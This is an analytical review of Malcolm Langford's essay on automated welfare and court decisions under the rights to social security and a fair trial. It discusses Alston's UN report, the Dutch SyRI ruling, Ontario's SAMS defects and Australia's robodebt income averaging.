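# Malcolm Langford's "Taming the Digital Leviathan": automated decisions by states and international human rights

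## What the essay argues

*Taming the Digital Leviathan* is an essay by Malcolm Langford about automated decision-making by welfare agencies and courts, in which software makes or largely determines a decision about a person. Leviathan, a biblical sea monster, is Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. The essay appeared on 27 April 2020 in *AJIL Unbound* (volume 114, pages 141–146), the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*. It belongs to a symposium on how artificial intelligence will affect international law, where other contributors wrote about driverless cars and NATO. VIROS, a Norwegian project with funding from the national research council, paid for part of the research.

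Langford is a professor of law at the University of Oslo. He is also in the leadership group of TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI, one of six national research centres for artificial intelligence, according to forskning.no's *Samarbeider KI-agenter logisk, kan de finne på å bestille en leiemorder* (2026).

Human rights scholars had mostly worried about this kind of software. Langford spends the first half of the essay reporting their worries, many of which he shares. In the second half, he addresses these scholars directly. Their critiques "deserve a full hearing", he writes, but critics should bring evidence, understand the administrative systems the software fits into, and remember that people make bad decisions too.

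### The two rights

Langford measures automation against two rights. The first is the right to social security, in Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, defined this right in *General Comment No. 19* (2008), an interpretation that is not binding in itself. The committee defined it as the right to obtain and keep benefits, in cash or in kind, without discrimination, when people face risks such as sickness, unemployment or old age. The right also protects people against arbitrary and unreasonable restrictions of their existing coverage.

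The treaty binds the 173 states that have joined it, by a count of the table in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*). They include Canada and Australia, where the two benefit scandals the essay discusses happened. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

The word "system" in the general comment matters for the essay. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says the right to social security first requires a "system", meaning one or more benefit schemes that are in place and able to pay out when one of the recognised risks occurs. National law should establish the system, public authorities must take responsibility for administering or supervising it effectively, and it should be sustainable enough to serve future generations. The word therefore refers to the schemes and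 their administration, not to computers.

Article 14 of a sister treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, guarantees the right to a fair trial. Anyone facing a criminal charge, or a legal dispute over their rights and obligations, is entitled to a "fair and public hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal", as the UN Human Rights Committee explained in *General Comment No. 32* (2007). Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is very similar. The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, according to its guide *to inform public officials about the state's obligations under the European Convention*.

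### An old ambition

The essay proper opens with history. In the 1970s, Langford recounts, scholars noticed that legal deduction looks a lot like computer programming: if a person meets these conditions, that result follows. They began to build rule-based systems, in which people write the rules and software applies them. He calls this "expert design". Already in 1972 Norway was using "fully automated legal decision-making" to calculate housing benefits. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program, which by Langford's description led users through an ordered set of questions to the correct legal result. (He calls it the British Citizenship Act, and a footnote turns "Logic Program" into "Logic Problem".)

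Efforts to automate law slumped in the 1990s because law was too complex and too dependent on the individual case for hand-written rules, and there was little money and few digital platforms for the programs to run on. Langford thinks those constraints have since loosened with the arrival of investment and machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from patterns in past data. By 2020 private firms were selling tools for legal research, contract drafting and finding relevant documents in litigation. Government departments and courts were moving from digitising their paperwork to experimenting with automated decisions.

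The Norwegian program from 1972 is the most useful example here because it shows that state automation did not begin with machine learning. Langford gives no error rate for the program and doesn't say what happened to people who disputed its results, so the example is not evidence that the automation worked well.

### The worries he reports

On welfare, Langford relies mainly on a 2019 report by Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, and their reports do not bind states. Alston's report examines the digital welfare state, meaning social protection run with digital data and software, including to determine eligibility, make payments and detect fraud. Langford draws three concerns from it.

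One worry is inaccuracy, as with the benefit software used in Ontario and Australia. Another is that the technology does not account for structural disadvantage, meaning the effects of poverty, racism and inequality. An agency may also decide one person's entitlement using a prediction based on the behaviour of a whole population group, and if the processing is secret, the person is unlikely to find out. The last worry is that digital reform looks neutral, so a government can use it as cover for policies it already wanted, such as smaller welfare budgets, fewer beneficiaries and harsher sanctions.

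Langford takes this last point seriously, calling it "an important recognition" of technology's power to shape how people think. He backs it with a 1978 article by Carolyn Miller, who argued that technology leads people to see it as truer and more objective than the alternatives, until what began as a means seems an inevitable end. He also cites other scholars in support. Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings fear that officials will stop giving reasons and lose their discretion. Paul Larkin argues that people without digital skills may struggle to reach services at all. Marie Burton's work suggests that serious and urgent cases may need a conversation, in person or by telephone.

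About courts he lists four worries, and they largely mirror the ones about welfare:

- Automated judging may be arbitrary or discriminatory. His example is COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, on which he notes that the literature is divided.
- It may get the law wrong, because neither hand-written rules nor machine learning can cope with the particularity of legal decisions. Legislators may then rush to simplify the law until the software can handle it.
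- It may be secret. A litigant may get no reasons, and a company may refuse to disclose its algorithm on intellectual property grounds.
- It may widen the gap between litigants, if the better-resourced side learns to predict or game the software.

The earlier parts of the essay could read as another warning about automated decisions. In the final part, Langford remarks that human rights scholars have a strong "critical reflex" and poses three questions about how they ought to criticise.

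### What counts as the technology?

Langford argues that many critics look only at the artefact, such as the algorithm, the database or the digital method. Researchers who study science and technology usually define technology more broadly, as a system that includes the software and the staff, rules, institutions and know-how that produce a decision. By that definition, public administration is itself a technology, and humans are "just one element" of it. A clerk who compares a claimant's payslips with a printed table of thresholds is also following an algorithm. Langford thinks phrases like "robo-judging" hide this and obscure as much as they enlighten.

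Langford draws support from the rights to social security and a fair trial. The first begins with access to a "system", and the second depends on a complicated combination of people, procedures and rules. The legal argument is a little hasty, since the UN committee was writing about benefit schemes, while Langford borrows the term "system" from the study of technology. But the two uses overlap, because the committee holds public authorities responsible for administering benefits effectively, and that responsibility is the same whether a clerk or a program calculates the amount.

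Langford's more important argument is historical. Welfare offices and courts were instruments of control, exclusion, informal punishment and surveillance long before they had computers. Langford cites the legal historian Duncan Kennedy for the view that the welfare state's abuses helped push people across the political spectrum towards rights from the 1970s on. Critics who look only at the software risk "romanticizing" a humane, human-run state that never existed. Langford therefore wants critics to consider this history and ask whether a digital tool worsens or relieves existing abuses. He credits Alston with doing some of this by connecting the new tools of control to older austerity policies.

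If the technology is defined broadly enough to include the minister who chose the policy and the managers who removed the human check, then they too are responsible for a failure that looked like a bug. But with so many parts to consider, an agency can assign a little blame to each without holding any one responsible, and Langford offers no method for dividing up the responsibility.

### How much evidence is there?

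Langford complains that human rights fact-finders tend to prefer anecdotal and qualitative evidence, and he warns against "cherry-picking". He accepts that various studies support several of Alston's conclusions. But he doubts whether a scandal from the first months of a new program shows how the program performs once officials have had time to fix it, and he raises the Ontario case as a possible example.

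Langford argues that human decision-makers are black boxes too, as critics often say of algorithms. Their decisions can reflect implicit bias, racial animus, arbitrariness, custom, laziness and error. He also acknowledges that data-driven software has structural biases, which its determinism and lack of theory make worse, and that rule-based software is blunt and inflexible. He concludes that the debate should follow "a logic of minimizing danger", wherever the danger comes from.

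This is the essay's strongest idea, but also its least developed. Suppose that clerks wrongly refuse six claims in a hundred and a program wrongly refuses three. The principle seems to favour the program. But the clerks' mistakes may be scattered, while the program makes the same mistake about the same kind of claimant every time, and its mistakes may be much harder for claimants to get corrected. Whether the program reduces the danger depends on how the danger is measured. Langford sees the difficulty, since he asks what "metrics" should be used to judge automation, but he doesn't propose any.

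Langford has since made the 2020 argument in more general form. In *Tillit til KI* ("Trust in AI"), a set of lecture slides from his time at TRUST, he distinguishes two errors: trusting a system more than it deserves, which causes harm, and trusting it less, which forfeits benefits. The aim is trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness, which somebody still has to measure.

### How should states and citizens respond?

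On regulation, Alston had listed duties for governments. As Langford summarises them, states should give digital reforms a basis in law, teach digital skills and keep non-digital routes open, preserve fair eligibility and dignity, limit the use of data for harassment and surveillance, open the policy to democratic debate, and hold public and private actors to account. Langford calls this a classic human rights approach and compares it to Pareto optimisation, economists' term for making changes that leave nobody worse off.

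The two tests can conflict, because minimising danger concerns total harm, while the Pareto test requires that no individual be made worse off. A program that halves the number of wrong refusals but cuts off some people whom a clerk would have paid passes the danger test and fails the Pareto test. The essay endorses minimising danger but doesn't say whether the Pareto test still applies, and an agency would need to know which one governs.

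Langford argues that legal safeguards will probably fall short by themselves. Holding the digital Leviathan to account "will also require new digital tools" for citizens and their advocates. He reasons that an agency that can issue decisions automatically can outpace people who must write each objection by hand. His examples of such tools are a website that automated complaints against Australia's robodebt scheme and JustBot, an application that helps people apply to the European Court of Human Rights. He concedes that hardly any legal technology serves the public interest, and that Alston is right to see cost savings and efficiency as the main motive for automation. He therefore closes by calling for public and private investment in "digital accountability".

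Langford has just told critics to be careful with anecdotal evidence, but here he relies on two promising anecdotes himself. He doesn't report how many complaints the Australian website generated, how many of them succeeded, or whether JustBot's users did better than other applicants.

### Is he a sceptic of human rights law?

The law professor Shubha Ghosh reviewed the essay in April 2023 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. The review also covered an essay by Daragh Murray from the same symposium. Ghosh wrote that one of the two authors is "skeptical of human rights law and its potentially luddite tendencies" while the other champions the democratic values that law embodies. Ghosh doesn't say which is which, but the second description fits Murray, who wants states to justify an AI system before they deploy it, so the sceptic must be Langford.

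The text only partly supports this label. Langford doubts that the classic list of legal duties is enough, and he is impatient with the habits of human rights scholars, but he never suggests that either right is mistaken, outdated or an obstacle to useful technology. He wants the human rights community to arm itself with "digital weapons", and his last sentence is about making automation advance human rights. A fairer label would be "sceptical of human rights critics, and of law as the only remedy".

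In another respect, Ghosh's review makes the essay sound more legal than it is. It presents the right to a fair trial as a remedy Langford proposes for discrimination, secrecy and unequal resources. But Langford lists those problems as other people's concerns and never explains how the right would address them.

### The law he leaves out

The essay is only six pages long and leaves out most of the legal analysis. It cites Article 9, on the right to social security, only in a footnote. It cites no treaty article on the right to a fair trial, and no court judgment on either right. To support the claim that welfare cuts challenge the right to social security, Langford cites the general comment's paragraph on the benefit "system", although a different paragraph deals with cuts directly. There, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applies a strong presumption against deliberate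 steps backwards and requires the state to prove that it considered all the alternatives.

The law the essay omits also connects the rights to social security and a fair trial, which the essay treats as separate examples. The UN Human Rights Committee says the fair-trial guarantee covers disputes over social security benefits. The Council of Europe reports the same for Article 6, provided the claimant has a right to the benefit and the agency is not simply exercising discretion. A person who challenges an automated benefit decision can therefore invoke both rights.

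Some of this would have helped Langford. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a tribunal to decide such a dispute in at least one stage, so software could take the first decision if a real tribunal can decide the dispute afterwards. This means judging the whole arrangement, as Langford recommends in his first question. The committee also gives several of the critics' worries a legal basis. Each side must have the chance to contest all the other side's arguments and evidence, which is hard to do when an algorithm is secret, and both sides must have the same procedural rights.

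Other parts would have complicated Langford's argument. The same committee treats the competence, independence and impartiality of a tribunal as an absolute right, without exceptions, so a state can't accept a less impartial tribunal in exchange for fewer mistakes overall. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights rules out, under any circumstances, depriving anyone of benefits on discriminatory grounds or of the minimum essential level of benefits. Even an authority with a low error rate must, before interfering with someone's social security, give reasonable notice, disclose what it proposes in full and in good time, consult the people affected, and provide legal recourse and help in using it.

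## The UN report on the digital welfare state and the Dutch SyRI case

Alston's report on the digital welfare state is a good test of whether the critics really have the habits Langford complains about. Alston (2019), in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, warned the UN General Assembly that governments risked "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". He prepared the report with Christiaan van Veen, who ran a project on digital welfare states at New York University's law school. They drew on Alston's official visits to the United States and the United Kingdom, two meetings with scholars and digital rights groups, and some 60 submissions from 34 countries, sent by 22 governments as well as campaign groups, academics and individuals.

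Alston distinguishes six uses of digital technology in welfare:

| Use | An example Alston gives |
| --- | --- |
| Checking identity | Aadhaar, an Indian database of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of over 1.2 billion people, who need it to get benefits |
| Assessing eligibility | Ontario's benefit software |
| Calculating and paying benefits | Australia's robodebt scheme |
| Preventing and detecting fraud | SyRI in the Netherlands |
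| Scoring risk and classifying need | An Austrian algorithm that sorts jobseekers to determine what help they get |
| Communicating with claimants | A Swedish system for jobseekers, reversed in 2018 after problems that probably made up to 15 per cent of its decisions wrong |

Some of this, such as a fingerprint database, isn't automated decision-making. But claimants whose fingerprints the scanner can't read may be unable to continue with their claims, and Alston notes that a lifetime of manual labour often leaves people with unreadable prints.

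### Surveillance

Alston's most serious charge is that governments use these technologies to watch and punish poor people. People who depend on a benefit can't easily refuse to hand over their data, so in effect they give up their privacy to get social security. Agencies then match data that they used to hold separately. Alston thinks a change of government or an emergency could end any promise governments make to keep the files apart.

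Alston adds that much apparent welfare fraud comes from confusing rules and from errors that claimants can't correct. The more records an agency compares, the more inconsistencies it will find, and it can hold them against a person indefinitely. Private companies, which have their own motives, increasingly do some of the monitoring. Alston believes that better-off people would never put up with such treatment.

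The evidence for these claims is uneven. Alston often relies on newspaper articles and on submissions from advocacy groups. Submissions can show what goes wrong but not how often, and the Swedish figure is one of the few error rates he gives. He expects readers to call the report one-sided and replies that technology already has plenty of "cheerleaders" and too few people examining its downsides. That is a reason to write about the risks, but it doesn't show how large they are.

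### What Alston wants governments to do

Alston wants every system to have a legal basis. Aadhaar and SyRI started without one, and when a government skips legislation, it also skips the debate in which the public could have shaped the system. He also wants a genuine non-digital option, because "digital by choice" usually turns into digital only. In the United Kingdom in 2019, 11.9 million people, 22 per cent of the population, lacked the digital skills needed for everyday life. He thinks governments should teach those skills, help people get equipment and internet access, and design the systems with the people who will use them.

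He wants binding law for private firms, which design and even run large parts of the digital welfare state in what he calls an almost "human rights-free zone". Their voluntary ethics codes usually mention human rights but leave out the substance of human rights law. Confidentiality clauses and intellectual property rules make it hard to find out what the firms do.

Alston is least precise about privacy. He describes the dangers of surveillance at length and condemns unrestricted data matching, but doesn't say which data an agency may match or how long it may keep them.

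### How far apart are Alston and Langford?

Alston and Langford are closer on history than Langford's warning about a romanticised past suggests. Alston calls the heavier surveillance of the poor "hardly an original observation". He cites Charles Reich, who wrote in the 1960s about the controls on American welfare recipients, and Michel Foucault, who wrote in 1975 about techniques for disciplining the poorer classes. He also insists that welfare technologies reflect political choices, which fits Langford's preferred broad definition of technology.

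The warning does apply to one passage, where Alston writes that digitisation has often come with "a complete reversal of the traditional notion" that the state should answer to the individual. He offers no evidence that welfare offices used to follow this notion, and Reich's account suggests that many didn't.

Alston accepts that the technology has "huge potential", and says it could make an immense difference to poorer people if governments fundamentally changed their policies.

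This is also why Langford's comparison with Pareto optimisation doesn't quite fit. It suits Alston's safeguards, such as keeping a paper form available so that people without internet access don't lose out. But Alston finishes by asking how technology could turn "existing or even expanded" welfare budgets into a higher standard of living for vulnerable people. A reform that left every claimant as poor as before would pass the Pareto test without meeting that goal. Alston would also welcome an expanded budget, which might fail the Pareto test because somebody has to pay for it.

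Langford and Alston differ over when to judge a system and by what standard. Langford is willing to look past an experimental phase and compare the software's mistakes with those of people. Alston wants governments to consider openly, before they switch to digital systems, why they are doing it and for whom. He also counts losses of dignity and choice, which error rates don't measure. Suppose a program makes fewer mistakes than clerks but can't consider that a claimant missed an appointment to care for a sick relative. Langford's principle might favour the program, and Alston would object to it. But Alston never compares machine error with human error, so he offers little to a claimant who would rather face a rigid program than a prejudiced clerk.

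Alston and Langford also propose different remedies, though a government could adopt both. Alston relies mainly on the state to regulate companies and restrain itself, while Langford wants citizens to have their own digital tools.

### How SyRI worked

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (System Risk Indication), was a Dutch government instrument for flagging people who might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI legislation without any meaningful debate, after nearly a decade of pilot projects with no specific legal basis, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, an article by van Veen. The procedure, as set out in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), went like this:

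1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. They supplied data they already held. The rules allowed 17 categories, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions and benefits.
3. A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau linked the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged anyone whose risk score reached a threshold.
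4. The foundation decoded the flagged files. Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked them for false alarms, and the minister sent "risk reports" on the remaining people to the agencies.

A risk report marked a person as worth investigating but did not stop their benefit. It could stay in a register for two years. The police and prosecutors could ask for it, but nobody had to tell the person concerned.

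The state kept the warning signs secret so that people couldn't adapt to them. At the hearing in October 2019, its lawyer cited an earlier project in which officials had used water consumption to catch claimants who falsely said they lived alone. The lawyer argued that if people knew about this, they might leave their taps running. Some of the audience snickered, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), which van Veen also wrote.

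The judges then asked why SyRI had run only in poor neighbourhoods. The lawyer conceded that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud there. They chose these areas because more of the residents were on benefits.

### What Alston told the court, and what it decided

Privacy groups started the case, and the country's largest trade union later joined them. Alston submitted a brief as *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers a court information or arguments. As Leijten explains in *The Dutch SyRI Case*, Alston argued that SyRI threatened the right to social security as well as privacy. He wrote that few welfare recipients commit fraud, so they have a right "not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring". According to OpenGlobalRights, he also pointed out that comparable systems for catching tax fraud by better-off people had met fierce opposition and soon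 disappeared.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. It declared the provisions on SyRI not binding. The court did not base its ruling on the right to social security.

The judges agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a "pressing social need" and that the government should use new technology for it. The claimants had objected that the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

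The state lost because the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had not shown the risk model even to the court, so the judges couldn't verify its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree with fixed indicators, which would make it a rule-based system. They accepted for the sake of the case that SyRI wasn't using machine learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed for it. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It was hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not process, and no independent body had to check beforehand whether a project needed the data.

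The judges were cautious in their findings on discrimination. They saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example with poverty or an immigration background, and without access to the model they couldn't tell whether the safeguards addressed that risk. But they said that using SyRI only in poor districts was not necessarily disproportionate. Van Veen writes that the court concluded such targeting may lead to discrimination and stigma, which slightly overstates the ruling.

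The judges did not rule on the right to a fair trial or on whether SyRI broke the EU's ban on fully automated decisions. They also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models, and they left in place the separate provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. The council that represents clients of the Dutch benefit agencies could not take part as a claimant because it had no legal personality.

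Leijten explains why the case was decided on privacy grounds. Dutch courts can't test acts of parliament against the constitution, and they generally can't apply international social rights directly. The European Convention protects social security only in part. Lawyers therefore relied on privacy as the more promising argument, and Leijten regrets that this pushed the treatment of people on benefits into the background.

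According to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Alston celebrated the ruling as one of the first times any court had stopped welfare authorities, on human rights grounds, from using digital technology. The victory was narrower than his brief had sought. The court's reasoning might allow a government to run a similar program in the same neighbourhoods if it disclosed its risk model, used less data and appointed an independent reviewer.

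The judgment came out less than three months before Langford's essay, which doesn't discuss it. It would have supported his advice to look at the whole technological system, since the judges examined the legislation, the agencies, the analysts and the register along with the software. But it complicates his demand that critics bring evidence, because the state had the evidence about how SyRI worked and wouldn't share it with the critics or the judges.

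### Murray's test before deployment

Murray (2020), in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI*, bases the demand for advance justification on the European Convention, which requires that an interference with a right be "necessary in a democratic society". Murray turns this requirement into the questions of why the state needs the system and what else it could use.

To answer the first question, officials must name a specific objective, show why it matters, and state how they will use the system. They should also record their reasons. Murray's example is live facial recognition by the police. "Preventing crime" is too broad an objective because it covers nearly everything the police do, but finding people with outstanding arrest warrants in one part of a city is specific enough to assess.

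The second question requires a comparison with existing methods, such as identity checks or visits to a suspect's usual haunts. Murray distinguishes software that continues what officials already do, such as checking a traveller's face against a passport, from software that gives the state a new power, such as tracking people across a whole city's cameras. Murray calls the new power a "step-change" that needs a deeper assessment, and argues that savings may help justify a continuation but probably shouldn't count in favour of a step-change, because there is no like-for-like cost to compare.

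Langford's three questions are mainly about how to criticise and control automation. Murray adds a stage at which the state must justify using a system, and must not use it if the justification fails. For SyRI, this test would have required the authorities to show why they needed to search a particular neighbourhood, and a larger population of benefit recipients would hardly have been enough. They would also have had to consider the claimants' suggested alternative of stricter checks when people apply for benefits. The Hague court left it to the claimants to prove that such checks would be enough, and found that they hadn't.

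But the SyRI case also shows a weakness in Murray's proposal. The Dutch rules already required each participating agency to show that its data were necessary, that the harm was proportionate and that no less invasive method would reasonably do. These requirements cover much of Murray's test. Each agency assessed its own data, and the judges found that inadequate without an independent review of the whole project. Murray doesn't say who should check the state's answers. Murray's essay also leaves the assessment of harm for a later step, so it can't replace Langford's comparison of human and machine error.

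### Later UN work and European law

Recent reports by Alston's successor, Olivier De Schutter, cover broader subjects than welfare software. *Far-right populism and the future of social protection*, presented to the General Assembly in October 2025, argues that changes to social protection have increased distrust of institutions, which feeds far-right populism. Far-right movements then use the discontent to dismantle welfare or reserve it for an in-group. In June 2026 the Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a discussion with the new rapporteur, Elena Carolina Díaz Galán, about De Schutter's last reports, on "the manufacturing of poverty" and on eradicating poverty "beyond growth".

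Two European instruments are now more directly relevant to systems like SyRI. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) lists both among the major steps in AI regulation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has no special rules for benefits. It binds only states that ratify it, which must give people enough information to contest decisions that AI has substantially informed.

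The EU AI Act, also from 2024, classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Software that only flags people for investigation, as SyRI did, fits this description less clearly than software that decides claims. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so much ordinary benefit software may fall outside it. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

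## Benefit errors in Ontario and Australia

Both benefit scandals in Langford's essay came from rule-based software. Ontario's software applied the rules incorrectly, while Australia's used a rule that was itself illegal.

### Ontario's new computer system

In November 2014 the Canadian province of Ontario moved its welfare programs to the Social Assistance Management System, or SAMS. About 11,000 staff, most of them caseworkers, relied on it to determine eligibility, pay about C$6.6 billion a year, and send automatic letters to some 900,000 unemployed or disabled people. The fullest account of what went wrong is a 2015 audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, *SAMS—Social Assistance Management System*.

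The ministry in charge chose a "big-bang" launch, in which SAMS replaced the old system everywhere overnight. It knew this was risky and planned to test the software thoroughly first. But IBM delivered the converted client records late, so the ministry never ran a full pilot with real data. Testers skipped 16 per cent of the functions, and one in eight of those they tested failed. The committee that approved the launch knew that SAMS didn't meet the ministry's own criteria, but it didn't know the full extent of the problem because project staff had reported only 418 of the 737 serious defects they had found.

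Langford, like Alston, gives 1,132 as the number of eligibility errors. In the audit, the figure is a count of serious defects, which are faults in the system that produce a wrong result. The ministry had found 2,353 serious defects by the end of the audit, and 1,132 of them were in a category that covers wrong eligibility decisions, wrong payments and other functions that didn't work. The ministry knew about 257 of these 1,132 before the launch and found 875 afterwards. The other categories include faulty letters, inaccurate reports and slow performance. A single defect could affect one client or thousands, so 1,132 doesn't show how many people the faults in SAMS affected.

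The miscalculated benefits came to about C$140 million, with C$89 million in potential overpayments and C$51 million in potential underpayments. Langford's figure of US$101 million appears to be the same sum in American dollars. The total was too low in that it left out hundreds of defects that were still open, whose cost the ministry could calculate only after fixing them. But it could also overstate the harm, because caseworkers had already corrected some of the payments by hand.

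In one case, SAMS recorded an overpayment of C$2,900 that the client had never received, and began deducting C$32 a month to recover it, which would have taken more than seven years. The client noticed and told a caseworker, but the auditors pointed out that many clients can't check their payments or lack the confidence to dispute them. Another client, who had mental disabilities, spent money that SAMS had paid by mistake, and the bank then froze the client's account because the ministry was trying to recover the money.

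Caseworkers dealt with the defects through "workarounds", which were often laborious. SAMS rejected one client because it mishandled a day the client had once spent in jail, and it took 17 steps to override the decision. When caseworkers couldn't get SAMS to calculate the right amount, they could enter it themselves as an "undefined benefit". By July 2015 they had done this almost half a million times, paying out about C$130 million with no record of which benefits the money was for.

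### Did Ontario fix the errors?

Langford asks whether the Ontario government fixed the errors "after an experimental phase", since he found little sign of them in later audits. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario had already largely answered this in its 2017 follow-up. By December 2016, the ministry had fixed all 771 serious defects that were still open at the end of the first audit and was working on 196 newly identified ones.

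The ministry had also tried to find out who was still owed money. An outside consulting firm reviewed the C$140 million and concluded that caseworkers might have missed about C$59 million of the errors. The ministry checked 61 per cent of that amount and reported that every client in the sample had ended up with the right benefit. The auditors drew their own sample from the C$59 million and found the same.

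This is good evidence that Ontario repaired the known errors, but both samples came from the C$59 million, so neither tested the firm's view that caseworkers had dealt with the other C$81 million. The samples also couldn't reveal errors from defects that nobody had found yet. The follow-up didn't estimate how often SAMS was still paying the wrong amount across all 940,000 people then on assistance.

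The Auditor General's later audits of the welfare programs, in 2018 and 2019, don't settle this, because the ministry did not track why overpayments arose. An auditor therefore can't tell whether an overpayment came from a software fault or from a client reporting a new job late. This makes the absence of SAMS errors from later reports, which Langford noticed, weaker evidence than it seems.

"Experimental phase" also understates what happened. A pilot in a few offices would have been an experiment, but Ontario moved hundreds of thousands of people to the new software at once and could not go back to the old software after the launch.

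In other respects, the case supports Langford's view that critics should judge the whole technological system. The software that SAMS replaced was also faulty. In 2002, the auditors found that it couldn't accurately determine eligibility or benefit amounts, and two years later it was still producing errors "for reasons that could not be explained". Welfare was therefore already unreliable before SAMS, which fits Langford's warning against romanticising the past.

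The failure also had human causes, including the late data, the skipped tests and the misinformed committee. Staff did much of the repair, which left them less time for other work. At one office that kept count, client appointments fell from 612 in May 2014 to 325 in May 2015. A comparison of payment errors alone would leave out this lost time and make the software look more accurate than it was, because caseworkers corrected its errors in hours taken from other clients.

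### Income averaging

Australia's robodebt scheme, named by the media, began in 2015. Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their income in tax office records. Centrelink calculated benefits fortnight by fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme used income averaging, dividing a yearly income evenly over the fortnights.

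Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights this person has no income, claims a benefit and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and to have hidden A$13,000 in total.

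Suppose, as a simplification of the real rules, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$500, so the calculation shows an overpayment of A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$6,500, when the person actually owes nothing.

The calculation wrongly assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight, though the tax record was accurate and the division was correct. *Bringing robo-debts before the law*, an article in LSJ, an Australian law society journal, explained that averaging works only for someone with constant fortnightly earnings. It added that Centrelink must prove any debt it raises and can't shift that burden to the alleged debtor, which an Australian court had established in 1984. Under robodebt, the agency asked people to check or update their income details,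 and could raise a debt from the average without evidence of when they had earned the money.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) reported about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to carry out around 783,000 assessments in 2016–17.

Citing a 2019 article by Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor in Sydney, Langford writes that the scheme issued half a million flawed debt notices worth US$0.85 billion. Fuller official figures came out after the essay. According to the Labor MP Meryl Swanson, the responsible minister announced in May 2020 that officials had identified 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia valued the debts that the government promised to withdraw at A$1.763 billion. The government had recovered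 about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people.

Langford's count was therefore about right. His sum was roughly A$1.3 billion at the exchange rates of the time, less than the government demanded but more than it collected.

### How the scheme ended

By December 2016 journalists and the public were criticising the scheme heavily, and complaints to the Ombudsman had risen sharply. The government continued it for three more years. In November 2019 it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the alleged debtors, and the court declared her debt invalid. Carney wrote that the ruling exposed a "flagrant breach of the rule of law". The scheme ended in 2020, and the government agreed to refund the money.

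The refunds included interest and collection fees but, as Carney (2020) noted, no damages for the harm people had suffered. Other alleged debtors had started a class action in 2019, and the government settled it without a trial for A$112 million on top of the refunds. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that he held that the government had completely failed to make sure the alleged debts had a proper basis in law. He considered this especially serious because many of the people affected couldn't afford to pay and were poorly placed to understand or challenge the debts.

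The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It called robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), it found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

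The inquiry also uncovered documents that the class action's lawyers hadn't seen when they settled. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, two class members therefore asked the court in 2024 to reopen the settlement. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, without admitting liability, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The notice also provides for claims by people made mentally ill by the death of someone close to them, if a robodebt materially contributed to that death.

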